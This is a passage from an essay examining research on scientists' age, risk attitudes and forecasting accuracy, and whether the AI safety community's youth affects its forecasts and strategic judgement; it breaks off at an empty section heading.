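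Azoulay and colleagues went further in a 2015 version of the paper, concluding that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". In the 2019 version, they declined to make policy recommendations. They noted that gatekeeping can help a new field by giving its researchers shared assumptions and methods to build on, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

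### New ideas and old references

Other researchers have followed individuals through their careers, rather than comparing subfields as the study of deaths did. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya traced phrases that had become widely used, such as "polymerase chain reaction" (a technique for copying DNA), through nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on the ideas behind these phrases while the ideas were new.

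According to BioEd Online, the study used the number of years since each scientist's first publication because the scientists' ages were unavailable. The very newest scientists did not have the same lead over older ones in using new ideas as other early-career scientists did. The method measured willingness to use new ideas, which someone else may have thought of.

The papers most likely to use newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine, the first author usually carries out the work and the last author runs the laboratory. Papers by two young researchers or two experienced ones were less likely to use new ideas, which is evidence for mixed teams. Funding may explain part of the difference, if well-funded laboratories both hire more young researchers and buy new equipment sooner.

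Many AI safety fellowships also pair a young researcher with a mentor, but whether these pairs would have the same advantage depends on what the mentor contributes. The mentor may have been in the field for only a few years. Such a mentor could help a fellow choose a good question, but couldn't offer the decades of experience that some heads of biomedical laboratories have.

In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) studied the papers cited by 1.1 million researchers from all fields who had published for at least twenty years and written at least ten papers. The average paper a researcher cited was eight years old at the start of a career and twelve years old after forty years. The share of references at least ten years old rose from 25 to 40 percent.

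A typical scientist who began publishing in 1980 would have cited papers from 1972 on average, and by 2020 she would have cited papers from 2008. The average age of her references would have risen by 50 percent, from 8 years to 12. But the papers she cited would also have been 36 years newer after a 40-year career, so she would have kept up with most of what changed in her field.

References aged faster for researchers whose most cited paper came in the first five years of their career than for those whose most cited paper came after twenty years. This suggests that reputation matters as well as time. Someone who becomes famous for an idea at 28 has a reason to stay with it, and other people have reasons to keep asking about it.

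Researchers who had younger co-authors, moved to new institutions or took up new topics cited more recent work than their peers. These changes may have made them more open to new work, but people already interested in new work may also be more likely to move and to seek out younger colleagues.

Cui and colleagues also found that senior scientists criticised other people's work more often, and that critical citations tended to come from people more senior than those they criticised. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over thirty years. In the 2022 paper, however, they counted any citation that a computer model labelled "contrast or compare" as critical. This might include a sentence that only reports that a new method is faster than an old one.

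*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, by Cui, Lin and colleagues, later used a stricter definition of criticism, under which the citing sentence had to challenge or question the earlier work or express a different view. People labelled 20,000 examples by hand, and two senior scientists who checked 100 of the labels judged 89 percent accurate. Even accurate labels can't show whether the criticism was fair. Experienced scientists might criticise new papers because they are attached to old ideas, or because they are better at noticing mistakes.

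Cui, Wu and Evans found that fields with more scientists whose careers had lasted at least twenty years took up new topics more slowly. Ageing usually came before the slowdown, which they think suggests that it is a cause, though they say they can't identify the mechanism. A shortage of money could produce the same sequence. Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash found in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* (2023) that American chemistry faculties grew older mainly because they hired fewer new people and their professors retired later. A department that stops hiring for lack of money starts ageing straight away, and might start fewer new projects a few years later even if its professors remained as open-minded as before.

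### The dispute over disruptive science

Cui, Lin and colleagues published their later study in *Science* in May 2026. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, says it covered 12.5 million researchers with at least three publications between 1960 and 2020. The study distinguishes two kinds of creativity. "Novel" papers connect earlier ideas for the first time, while "disruptive" papers replace them. Scientists' papers became more novel and less disruptive as their careers went on.

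James Evans, one of the study's senior researchers, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". His colleague Lingfei Wu told Pittwire (2026), a University of Pittsburgh publication, that older people are "just creative differently", because they know more things to combine. Wu's description fits the findings better. In both studies, the average age of a scientist's references rose by only about one month per year of their career. If scientists became immune to new ideas, their references would age much faster.

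The finding about disruption depends on an index built from citations. It looks at later papers that cite the paper in question, and at those that cite the older work on its reference list:

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If all later papers cite the new paper and none of its references, D is 1, which is meant to show that the new paper has made the older ones unnecessary.

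Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that a paper can score well without changing anything. If only three later papers cite a paper or its references, and two cite the paper alone while one cites both, its score D is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, which is positive even though almost nobody has read the paper.

The published article contrasts China and India, which have young scientific workforces and more disruptive papers, with the United States and Britain. But in the study's own data, Larrègue and Gingras found that the most "disruptive" countries were Iraq and Nigeria, where over 56 percent of papers had a positive score on average. China's figure was 26.9 percent, although researchers in all three countries had published for about the same number of years. They suggest that the index may be reflecting the circumstances of small or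 underfunded research systems, or a preference for citing local work.

Their own explanation only partly succeeds. Countries with more researchers had a lower share of disruptive papers, but the correlation was only −0.20, so the size of a country's research system accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. They argue more persuasively that the index is unreliable than they do about what it measures instead. A recent study they cite found that disruption scores did not match researchers' assessments of their own papers either.

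Similar problems affect the claim that the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 made science more backward-looking. The *Science* article compared the age of the references used by American and British researchers. The gap was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. Larrègue and Gingras found that references had been getting older in both countries long before 1994. In a different database, the average reference from 1995 to 2024 was 9.9 years old in Britain and 10 in the United States.

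All of this is consistent with the simpler finding that individual scientists cite older work as their careers go on. According to Pittwire, the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first publication. People seem to form lasting attachments to what they read as students, which would produce cohort effects.

Senior scientists may also pass on their preferences. Cui, Lin and colleagues studied research groups and compared early drafts of papers with the versions published after review. They found that older researchers led younger ones to cite older work. A young author's references may therefore partly reflect an older colleague's taste.

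### Age at major discoveries

Studies of major discoveries don't need the disruption index, but they cover far fewer people. In *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*, Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011) studied 96 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010. The laureates were 41 on average when they did the prizewinning research.

Whether 41 is young depends on how old their colleagues were. The average NIH investigator was 39 in 1980 and 51 in 2008. Prizes usually come long after the research, so 1980 is the better comparison for most of these winners, which makes them about average in age. If most scientists are around 40, most discoveries will come from people around 40 even if age makes no difference.

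Newton worked out his theory of gravitation at 23 and Einstein did prize-winning work at 26, but such early achievements have become less typical. Luiggi's *Q&A* reports on a study that found that the age at which scientists do their most valuable work rose over the past century. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* reviews research suggesting that breakthroughs now come later and that mid-career may offer the best balance of creativity and practical experience.

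The answer also depends on whether we judge scientists by their average paper or their best ones. *Generational differences in international research collaboration* cites a study which found that researchers' average citations per paper declined until they were about 50, while their output of highly cited papers kept rising until they retired. An older scientist in that study might have averaged fewer citations per paper than a younger one and still have produced a larger number of important papers.

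Scientists who leave research complicate comparisons between younger and older scientists. A study described in Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* found that young scientists were more innovative on average, but also varied more. The older ones had "stood the test of time", since many weaker researchers had presumably left. If so, today's 60-year-olds were probably better than average at 30, and comparing them with today's 30-year-olds would understate how much an individual's creativity declines.

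Differences between generations could make the comparison misleading in the other direction. *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021) describes surveys of 5,367 Norwegian professors in 1982, 1992 and 2001. The results suggested that older professors might publish less because of when they entered the profession rather than because of their age. Someone hired when universities expected less research may have published little all along.

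Research outside universities is more relevant to AI companies. *The Age of Invention* (Bencks) reports on a study of more than 3.6 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2017. Older inventors relied more on experience and on new uses of past inventions, while younger inventors' patents were more forward-looking. This difference resembles the distinction between novel and disruptive papers, but the evidence comes from patents, so it doesn't rest only on how academics cite one another.

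### Incumbents in AI and in AI safety

The study of scientists' deaths may not apply to AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their results to fields with a different structure. Where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, for example, the people who control it may favour insiders as successors. The study also leaves open whether the results hold for industrial research, where companies follow the market. Both warnings apply to AI, because much of the most advanced research happens inside companies and needs enormous amounts of computing power.

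Still, the idea that people avoid challenging a dominant figure is plausible in many settings, and in this dispute both sides have dominant figures.

Senior AI researchers could discourage work on AI risk without blocking anyone's grant or paper. A young machine learning researcher who hears LeCun dismiss warnings about AI might reasonably choose another topic, and so might an established physicist considering a move into the field. If this happens often, a shortage of AI researchers working on catastrophic risk would be weak evidence about whether the risk is real.

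The effect may not be large today. Hinton and Bengio are at least as eminent as LeCun, and their warnings since 2023 have made it easier for others to take the subject seriously. In Gates's interviews, the researchers who accepted the risk arguments had higher h-indices than those who rejected them. Donors from outside the field have also funded AI safety work since 2016, so people who want to do it depend less on the approval of AI's leading figures.

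The AI safety community's leaders could have the same effect on doubts about its central claims. Most of its members have been in the field for only a few years, so someone who has worked there for ten could be an incumbent at 35. A 26-year-old who thinks a well-known alignment researcher's approach is hopeless, or that the danger is exaggerated, has to consider who will review their next grant application.

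The community also resembles the subfields where papers by outsiders increased least after a star's death. These papers rose by 7 percent where researchers mostly collaborated with one another, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. They rose by 9 percent where the star's collaborators held a large share of the funding, compared with 19 percent where collaborators held less. In AI safety, a few donors with ties to effective altruism provide much of the money outside the companies, and the publication Transformer has criticised how closely people in the community are connected. The differences between subfields could be due to chance, but they give little reason to assume that a small, close community will welcome challenges because its members are young.

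Young members may be worse placed to dissent than outsiders. Many of them learned the subject from its leading figures and hope to be hired by them, so they are more like an eminent scientist's collaborators. When eminent life scientists died, their collaborators published less, and people without such ties brought in the new ideas. A community could therefore have an average age of 30 and still depend on a few people's views, especially if most newcomers enter through the same fellowships.

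It is unclear how much dissent the community loses this way. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports more disagreement among experts than the interviewer had expected, which is evidence against a strong effect. But people who feel secure enough to give an interview about their disagreements may not be typical. Willingness to disagree with mainstream experts doesn't settle the question either, because someone could disagree with them and still defer heavily to the community's own experts.

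Researchers could study this in AI and AI safety without relying on deaths, because leading figures sometimes change subjects, join companies that publish little, or stop writing. Researchers could match the topics these people worked on with topics whose leading figures stayed, and see whether outsiders and critics published more after the departures. The results would be harder to interpret than those from the life sciences, because a researcher may leave a topic when it is already failing. The most useful cases would be people who left for reasons unrelated to their research, such as illness or a family move.

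## Age, experience and the quality of judgement

Citation records show how scientists' reading and loyalties change over a career, but they are less informative about how well people forecast or how they react to danger. The charge against the AI safety community is mostly about these two things, which psychologists have studied more directly.

People become less willing to take risks as they get older. This fits poorly with the claim that youth makes the community too alarmed. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have identified several traits and habits that correlate with accuracy, but they have paid little attention to age. Forecasts about AI itself have erred in both directions.

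### Willingness to take risks

*Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023) combines 26 samples from 12 long-running surveys, with 187,733 people in 19 countries. Each survey included questions about risk at least three times. People reported less willingness to take risks as they aged, both in general and in areas such as money, driving and work.

The pattern extends beyond rich countries. *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe*, by Mata, Josef and Hertwig, compared 147,118 people in 77 countries and found that older people were less inclined to take risks in the vast majority of those countries. In countries where life is harder, for example because many infants die, people of all ages tended to take more risks.

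In surveys of risk attitudes, as in surveys about AI, the effect of age is hard to separate from the effects of birth cohort and survey date. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) uses Dutch and German data and replaces the survey date with measures of conditions that might have changed people's attitudes at the time. If a recession makes everyone cautious, for instance, an analyst can control for the recession instead of the year. With this method, the paper finds that willingness to take risks falls steadily until about age 65 and more slowly afterwards.

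Studies using the big German survey partly disagree about how attitudes to risk change with age. *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study of 44,076 adults between 2004 and 2014, in which attitudes changed most among the youngest and oldest adults. A study summarised by the Berlin School of Economics found that risk-taking over money, work and leisure declined clearly with age, but found little change in risk-taking over health, in trusting others or in general attitudes to risk.

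These results come mostly from what people report about themselves. Psychologists also measure risk-taking by behaviour, for example in choices between gambles. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, found that people's results on behavioural tests vary much more from one occasion to the next than their self-reports do.

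Young people are probably somewhat more willing to take risks, at least with their money and careers. If this affected their views on a dangerous technology at all, it would make them less worried. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. If the younger would accept a risk of up to 15 percent for AI's benefits, and the older only 5 percent, the older will want to stop building AI and the younger will want to carry on.

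A critic could reply that youth changes how likely a catastrophe seems, not how much risk a person will accept, but the little evidence on this doesn't obviously support that reply. *The Life Span Development of Decision Making* (Josef, 2016) includes a paper that links age differences in risk-taking to how people perceive risks and rewards. If older people take fewer risks partly because they see more danger in them, we would expect them to see more danger in AI as well. However, the studies asked about everyday matters such as investments and driving, and people's views on these may not predict their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

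Risk-taking can better explain who joins the community, since young people are more willing to give up a secure, well-paid career for a small field.

### How much people change after their twenties

Many political psychologists think that attitudes are most changeable in early adulthood and then settle, an idea known as the impressionable years hypothesis. Research on personality gives it some indirect support. According to the review in *Basic or Adaptation*, people's personalities shift by about one standard deviation in "more mature" directions as they age, mostly in late adolescence and early adulthood. With a difference of that size, the average older adult would score as more mature than about 84 percent of young adults. Personality also becomes more stable with age, so someone who is unusually outgoing at 50 is likely to be unusually outgoing at 55.

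Personality is different from belief, of course. A person can become more conscientious between 22 and 35 without changing their mind about AI.

The same review shows why comparing age groups at a single date can mislead. In one study, younger adults were much more likely than older ones to describe themselves in terms of agency, roughly meaning assertiveness and self-direction (a correlation of −0.49 with age). Yet studies that followed the same people over time found that social dominance, a similar trait, increases with age. Both findings could be right if later generations are more assertive than earlier ones. Similarly, a poll that finds young adults more worried about AI could reflect their generation rather than their age.

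If beliefs about AI do settle early, the community's views will depend on what its members heard at 22, and they may still hold those views at 50. This could lead them to exaggerate the danger or to underestimate it, because people who are easy to persuade adopt the views of those around them. If one student joined a campus AI safety group and another joined a start-up in the same year, both would be impressionable, but only the first would come to think that AI is likely to kill everyone.

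### Who forecasts well

The best-known evidence on forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers that entered a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's volunteers made between 2011 and 2013. The volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greek debt. Their average age was 36, all had at least a bachelor's degree and 64 percent had some postgraduate training.

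The tournament used Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. If a question has two possible answers and a forecaster gives probability *p* to the one that turns out to be right, the score is:

(1 − *p*)² + (0 − (1 − *p*))² = 2(1 − *p*)²

Lower scores are better. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gave the right answer a probability of 80 percent would score 0.08, while 50 percent would score 0.5 and 20 percent would score 1.28. Some questions had more than two answers, and a person who treated every answer as equally likely would have scored 0.53 across all the questions. The volunteers averaged 0.30.

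Some forecasters were consistently better than others. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions closed. Over the remaining 174 questions, the gap between the two groups stayed above half a standard deviation.

The table shows which factors were associated with accuracy in the project. The figures for deliberation time and updating come from a later review by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023).

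| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Most of these relationships are modest. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. The link with updating is stronger, but it reflects timing as well as skill, since someone who revises a forecast the day before the deadline knows more than someone who last looked a month earlier.

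The project assigned people to teams and training at random, so those results deserve more trust than their size suggests. A team didn't do better just because good forecasters had chosen to join it. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases and average several estimates, and it warned them about wishful thinking, none of which requires a long career.

Updating often is also different from being easily swayed. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, people who revised their forecasts in large jumps were much less accurate than people who moved in small steps (the size of revisions had a correlation of 0.49 with error). Whatever the truth about AI, it is a bad sign when a student who has never thought about it becomes nearly certain of doom after one weekend of reading, or when a professor changes nothing for ten years and then reverses everything.

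Mellers and colleagues did not set out to test age as a predictor of forecasting accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations from 16 studies, and their table has none for age either. It does include some characteristics that tend to come with seniority. More education was associated with slightly better forecasts, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.03 in two samples. The h-index had a correlation of zero with accuracy in one study and 0.15 in another.

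Philip Tetlock, who later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, found in a study of political experts that those most in demand as advisers and commentators were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). Young people, whom critics usually associate with overconfidence, are rarely in such demand.

A later tournament did include age. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied 326 volunteers who forecast 188 world events in 2018. Their ages varied widely, with a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 14 years. A model that combined age, gender, education, intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge and overconfidence explained 14 percent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Most of that came from education, intelligence and thinking style, so age could explain little.

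The model could have missed part of the effect of age. Any advantage older people gain from having had more education would appear in the model as an effect of education, and any disadvantage from slower reasoning would appear as an effect of intelligence. Still, the results don't suggest that a 55-year-old is a much better or worse forecaster than a 25-year-old with similar abilities.

Himmelstein and colleagues also found that once 20 questions had resolved, people's records in the tournament predicted their later accuracy better than everything else the researchers knew about them. So anyone deciding how much to trust a young AI forecaster would learn more from 20 of that person's resolved forecasts than from their age.

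### When experience helps

Tournament forecasters seem to improve with practice. In the Good Judgment Project, intelligence test scores had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and only 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues thought practice might partly make up for differences in ability. But forecasting practice is a particular kind of experience, in which the volunteers attempted an average of 121 questions each and saw their scores change whenever a question closed. Most questions were open for a few months.

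Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that experience makes people's judgement reliable only when their surroundings contain regular patterns to learn and they find out soon enough whether they were right. Few careers meet both conditions. A weather forecaster knows the next day whether it rained, but an official who warns that a policy will fail in fifteen years may have retired before anyone can tell.

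Without those conditions, experience can make judgement worse. Mellers and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Reyna and others which found that intelligence analysts were more likely than students to change their choice when the same outcomes were worded differently (a framing effect). The analysts may have picked up bad habits from years of work with little feedback. Tetlock's political experts also struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance, in forecasts up to five years ahead.

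Forecasting AI partly meets the conditions. Companies release new models every few months, so anyone who predicts a benchmark score or a company's revenue will soon know the result. Someone with five years in AI could have made and checked dozens of such forecasts. Nobody can practise forecasting the arrival of human-level AI this way, because it will happen at most once. A researcher who predicted in 2016 that human-level AI was 45 years away may not learn whether that was right until 2061.

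The patterns people learn from experience also change. A person who learned between 1990 and 2010 that computers are bad at language and good at arithmetic would have been poorly prepared for language models that wrote fluent essays and made mistakes in long division. The person's confidence in that lesson was reasonable, because it had been correct for decades.

Experience of government should be more useful for questions about government. A former Senate aide has seen dozens of bills die in committee, and learned the outcome of each within two years. The aide's opinion is therefore worth having when an AI safety group wants to know whether Congress will pass a law on frontier models. The aide has no such advantage in predicting whether AI will match human researchers by 2032. Critics who complain of inexperience often fail to distinguish these two kinds of question, as do people in the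 community who think that being right about AI makes them good judges of politics.

### People who remember earlier booms

The best argument for listening to older people about timelines is that impressive AI demonstrations have repeatedly led capable people to expect far more than they got. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Early enthusiasm for neural networks collapsed within a few years. In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, and lost interest when these proved brittle and expensive to maintain.

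Someone who worked through one of these collapses learned things that are hard to learn from a benchmark, such as how much easier it is to build a demonstration than a product, how researchers talk when they need money, and how convincing the last boom felt from the inside.

The tournaments give this argument some support. Forecasters who mentioned comparable past cases in their explanations were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32 in two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed. Forecasters who wrote more about the future were less accurate.

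A simple rule can show how much past failures might matter. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed after *s* successes in *n* attempts:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who has seen three promises of human-level AI fail would give the fourth a (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20 percent, chance of being kept. Someone who has seen none would apply the same rule with no data and start at 1/2, or 50 percent.

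But a 24-year-old can get the same data from a book. Once she knows about the three failures, the rule gives her 20 percent too. Living through a collapse may make its lessons more vivid, which could help people who would otherwise ignore history, but it doesn't add failures to the count.

Very few people have this kind of experience. Someone who started work at 22 in 1987, around the end of the boom in expert systems, is 61 in 2026. A 50-year-old who has spent a career in banking or the civil service never saw an AI boom fail from the inside. If memory of past booms matters most, the community would need a few retired AI researchers, and it would not help to hire managers in their forties.

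The usual reply to the argument is that the old pattern may no longer hold. Laplace's rule treats all booms as alike, but the present one differs from earlier ones in ways that could matter. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and expert systems never produced anything comparable. Some members of a large forecasting panel still think that AI companies' rising valuations and the rush to build data centres are a bubble. Even if they are right, AI could keep advancing, just as the internet kept growing after investors in internet companies lost fortunes in 2000.

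How much the old failures should count depends on how strong the new evidence is. Suppose the evidence since 2022 is four times as likely if human-level AI is close as if it isn't. The person who started at 20 percent should move to 50 percent, and the person who started at 50 percent to 80 percent, so they are still far apart. If the evidence is a hundred times as likely, they should move to about 96 and 99 percent. Memories of past booms matter most while the evidence is ambiguous, and a person who gives them the same weight every year, whatever AI systems can do, is no longer learning from experience.

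A long record of correct scepticism is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who has said every year since 1965 that human-level AI is more than ten years away has been right at least fifty times. They would have the same record today if it were going to arrive in 2030, because only their predictions from the last few years would be wrong, and nobody can check those yet.

People have also drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. Hinton worked on neural networks through years when most of the field had given up on them, and then saw them become the dominant approach in AI. He presumably learned that experts can be wrong when they call an approach hopeless. Hinton and the sceptics of his generation remember the same events, but they disagree about which of those events resembles the present.

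### How AI forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of forecasters about AI every month. Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, people who either finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of the intelligence agency's tournament or did exceptionally well on a public forecasting site.

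In late 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the median forecast for 2030, on problems from the third quarter of 2025, by the time the institute reported the results.

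In absolute terms, the experts' forecast was off by only about three problems. A reader pointed out that this set had just 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast corresponds to about two. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and between them they had solved three. Later problem sets could also be harder. But the institute had previously found that both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

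*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, went wrong in the other direction. The scenario describes AI companies automating all coding at the start of 2027 and developing superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The project later revised this to about 75 percent.

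At 65 percent of the predicted pace, events that the scenario places one year apart would be about 18 months apart. Counting from April 2025, the year of rapid change that the scenario puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The project used the 65 percent figure but also allowed for the slower growth it expects in computing power, which gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

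The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all fifteen predictions equally gives a median pace of 84 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, where the scenario did well. The authors preferred to average by category, which made their forecast look worse. They also found an error in their published graph of the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete. Progress was 66 percent as fast as the faulty graph showed, but 104 percent as fast as the underlying model predicted.

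Other forecasts were similarly mixed. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast AI's results for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something close to the worldview of *AI 2027*. The survey's respondents overestimated progress on a software engineering test and underestimated leading AI companies' revenue by half.

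An earlier forecast from inside the AI safety community greatly underestimated how fast AI algorithms would become more efficient. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when AI might transform the economy, partly from the rate of this improvement. According to Alexander's later review of her work, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the true rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient and the second 243 times. She had relied mainly on a single study of an old image-recognition task on which most of the easy gains had already happened.

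| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | too slow |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, a software test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | too fast |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | too fast |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly too slow |
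| Cotra: yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 30% | about 200% | too slow |

Whether a forecast is too high or too low seems to depend at least as much on the question as on the forecaster. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on a software benchmark and slightly underestimated revenue. Cotra, who worked for the foundation that paid for much of the community's growth, still underestimated progress in algorithms.

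Some forecasts from the community look very good in hindsight. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recalls a 2021 blog post in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, predicted what AI would be like by 2026. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, thinks a reader who didn't know the post's date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history. The example is impressive, but people remember it because it came true. Judging the community by its 2021 forecasts would require finding the others too, including the forgotten ones.

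*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known forecast, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, it rates three as on track, two as undecided, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong: that open-source models would fall behind. One person graded the predictions and invited others to check the results, so a stricter judge might well have reached a different count.

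### Why these records don't settle the matter

The forecasts people care about most are still unresolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts thus in effect give it about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, half of the 80 percent.

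Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect faster progress but have become more cautious. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. These dates are not directly comparable with the panel's, because the panel's definition of general intelligence is much more demanding. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

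The groups differ in too many other ways for this to be simply a contest between cautious older experts and excitable young people. The expert panel includes technical staff at AI companies, some of whom are probably younger than the *AI 2027* team. Lifland is himself a superforecaster, and according to Astral Codex Ten he ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research organisation. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. The team had also chosen to spend months on a scenario about rapid progress, while many people on the panel think about AI timelines only when surveyed. Any of these differences could affect a forecast more than age does, and surveys of AI researchers show that seniority has little visible effect on timelines within the field.

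Better data may already exist. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants could not change their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. If the organisers know the participants' ages and careers, they could check whether younger people did better on the AI questions that have since resolved, and whether any difference remained among people of the same profession.

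That would test judgement about progress, which is different from judgement about danger. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk examined each other's arguments. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

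Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group had better judgement. The sceptics put the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by then at 99.88 percent and the concerned group put it at 80 percent, so if none occurs, the result would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1. Someone who began undecided between the groups should then be 56 percent confident in the sceptics. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 167 to 1, but by then it would probably be too late for anyone to use the result.

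## Strategic mistakes blamed on inexperience

Critics blame the AI safety community's inexperience for mistakes in politics and in running organisations, as well as for its forecasts. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, where a director testified that an inexperienced board had rushed the dismissal of the chief executive. Experts inside the community mostly blame its mistakes on other things, such as insularity and too much abstract theory.

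### What insiders regret

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 whether the community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly (4 of the 6 said some voices were too extreme or weird) | 6 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
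| Not thinking independently | 4 |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |
| Being too close to AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |

Nobody in McLean's account blamed youth or short careers, though some complained about a lack of expertise. Alex Turner criticised people for using loose analogies to reason about subjects they don't know. Gillian Hadfield thought researchers misunderstood human values because they didn't consult social scientists. But that mistake may depend more on a researcher's field than on age, since a 60-year-old computer scientist could make it too.

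The experts who thought the community had neglected policy gave reasons other than inexperience. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of government among rationalists, and Holly Elmore thought people wanted the solution to be the technical work they already enjoyed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the neglect of the public as partly deliberate, because people feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to worry, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

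The experts' silence about youth is only weak evidence that it didn't matter. McLean didn't ask about it, and his summary leaves out some of the less common answers. If one in ten such experts would have blamed youth, there would be a 17 percent chance (0.9¹⁷) that none of the 17 did. He also chose people partly for their seniority. He could not get an interview with anyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky founded, which several interviewees criticised.

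### Shortages of senior people

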